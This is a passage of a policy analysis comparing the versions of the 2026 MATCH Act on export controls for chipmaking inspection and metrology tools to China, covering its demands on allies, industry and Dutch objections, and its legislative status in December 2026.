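### The versions of the MATCH Act

Congress took up several of these ideas in 2026. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in the House on 2 April, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate bill of the same name on 13 April. In a press release from Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, Ricketts called the existing rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that China gets around with front companies.

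Both bills would ban the sale and servicing of certain equipment countrywide, and would bar all equipment, however ordinary, from certain facilities. Neither ban applies to existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run.

Baumgartner then narrowed the House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated 20 April, replaced the bill's whole text. Baumgartner also proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June.

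| Version | Inspection and metrology tools under the countrywide ban | Facilities barred from all tools | Time for allies to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House and Senate bills as introduced | EUV mask inspection, patterned wafer inspection, wafer shape, overlay | Advanced factories, Chinese toolmakers, and any facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or their affiliates and partners | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
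| House substitute and June amendment | EUV mask inspection | Advanced factories, Chinese toolmakers, and facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC under existing restrictions | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

The original bills cover wafer inspection because they include all of entry 3B993, except any items that government agencies remove. The later House texts cover only the DUV scanners in that entry. They also keep 3B002, but its EUV mask inspection tools already need a licence for all of China. So neither of the later texts would add any inspection or metrology tool to the countrywide controls by name.

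None of the versions lists 3B994, which covers film and critical-dimension tools, but one clause in the original bills could still cover them. The clause applies to all equipment that needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern", and those countries include Iran and North Korea. Even tools in the old entry 3B992 need a licence for Iran, so a literal reading would ban exports of almost every inspection tool to China. The sponsors probably meant equipment that already needs a licence for every buyer in China, because otherwise they had no reason to list 3B993. The June amendment drops the clause.

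The proposals give very different results when applied to the seven made-up tools used earlier to test the December 2024 entries. These results assume that the unpatterned wafer inspector and the overlay tool handle 300 mm wafers.

| Rule | Tools that no Chinese-owned factory could freely buy |
| --- | --- |
| Current rules | None |
| McGuire's 300 mm rule | Six, all except the 200 mm inspector |
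| McGuire's rule for 3B993 and 3B994 | Two: the 20 nm inspector, and the film tool with software for non-planar transistors |
| MATCH Act as introduced | One: the 20 nm inspector |
| House substitute and June amendment | None |

Agencies could still add tools to the ban later. Every version requires a yearly review to identify equipment that China can't make in large numbers at a comparable standard. The U.S. Senate bill defines large numbers as enough to meet 75% of demand from the countries of concern. KLA's optical inspection tools would almost certainly qualify, since Chinese toolmakers are still far from supplying that much. But the later texts would ban wafer inspection tools only if agencies decided to add them, whereas the original bills would ban them unless agencies removed them.

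The changes to the list of facilities matter just as much. The original bills cover subsidiaries, joint ventures and research partners, which directly addresses neighbouring plants and unlisted affiliates. They also name Hua Hong, so KLA could no longer sell it older-chip tools that it might later use for advanced chips. The later House texts leave out Hua Hong, Huawei and the clause on affiliates. They would cover a Hua Hong factory only once it was making advanced chips, which brings back the problem of factories upgrading after the tools are delivered.

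The wording on SMIC is also unclear. The later texts cover any facility "of any entity" in a group that includes SMIC "that is restricted" under US rules. If "restricted" describes the company, the texts cover all of SMIC's plants, but if it describes the facility, a new 28 nm plant outside the existing restrictions could still buy inspection tools.

All versions would hurt Skyverse, because they bar Chinese toolmakers from receiving American or allied equipment and parts. The original House bill names Skyverse among the companies that "warrant comprehensive export controls".

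### What the bill would require of allies

Under every version, the US government would first ask allied countries to adopt the same countrywide bans and stop all tool sales to the restricted facilities. If they didn't do so in time, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' exports. It would claim authority over any machine that contains American content or a chip made using American technology, which in practice means nearly every modern tool.

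The MATCH Act would close a gap in the current lists of controlled inspection and metrology tools. Neither the new US entries nor Japan's version of them covers Hitachi High-Tech's electron microscopes for measuring critical dimensions. Under the act, Japan would have to keep these microscopes out of advanced Chinese factories, or the United States would try to do so itself.

The original bills would also require Japan and the Netherlands to refuse sales of the better wafer inspection and overlay tools to all Chinese-owned factories, including those that make only older chips. The later House texts do not automatically require this. They also include a clause stating that they do not direct the US government to impose controls that its allies don't match in practice. That clause would protect American toolmakers from losing sales to foreign competitors.

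CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the bill's main targets as ASML, Nikon and Canon, which all make lithography machines. This may explain why Baumgartner kept scanners in the bill and dropped inspection tools. American companies don't make advanced scanners, so banning them costs American toolmakers little directly. A ban on wafer inspection tools would fall mostly on KLA. This explanation is an inference, since the House texts don't give a reason for the change.

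### Objections from industry, the Netherlands and the EU

ASML has called the bill a bad idea and argues that cutting China off would lead it to develop its own equipment faster, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The evidence for inspection tools is mixed. Skyverse grew no faster after the December 2024 controls, but those controls left most older factories free to buy from KLA. A countrywide ban would make all of those factories potential Skyverse customers, so the past few years are a poor guide to what would happen under one.

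ASML also has a lot of money at stake, since China accounts for about a fifth of its sales. It could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan's estimate is lower. It expects the MATCH Act to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, as 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. These figures mainly concern scanners and their servicing, not ASML's smaller business in overlay and electron-beam tools.

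The Dutch government objects mostly on grounds of sovereignty, saying that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies may export. 快科技 reported in November that members of the Dutch parliament supported this position. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation instead of having one country impose them. China's government has also attacked the bill, calling the proposed US measures a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

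Supporters answer the Dutch objection by pointing out that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have been negotiating since 2022, and that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers grew fastest during that time. This is a good argument for restricting the same buyers, but a weaker one for a countrywide ban on inspection tools, because the main supplier of those tools is American and BIS could act without anyone else's agreement.

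### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Supporters have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill. The House approved its defence bill in July on a mostly party-line vote, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported. In the Senate, leaders put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into a package of amendments. All three faced significant opposition in the tech industry, according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). Democrats then blocked debate on the defence bill for unrelated reasons, including the war with Iran and the bill's cost.

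The measures seemed close to passing in early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills.

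Within days the MATCH Act was in doubt again. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop the bill.

If the legislation passes, its effect on inspection tools will depend on the wording. On 5 December 葉 reported that allies would have 150 days to comply, which matches the bills as introduced, not the later House texts. If Congress also keeps the original equipment list, KLA could lose the right to sell its better wafer inspection and overlay tools to any Chinese-owned factory. If Congress uses the June list instead, those sales will still depend on the buyer.
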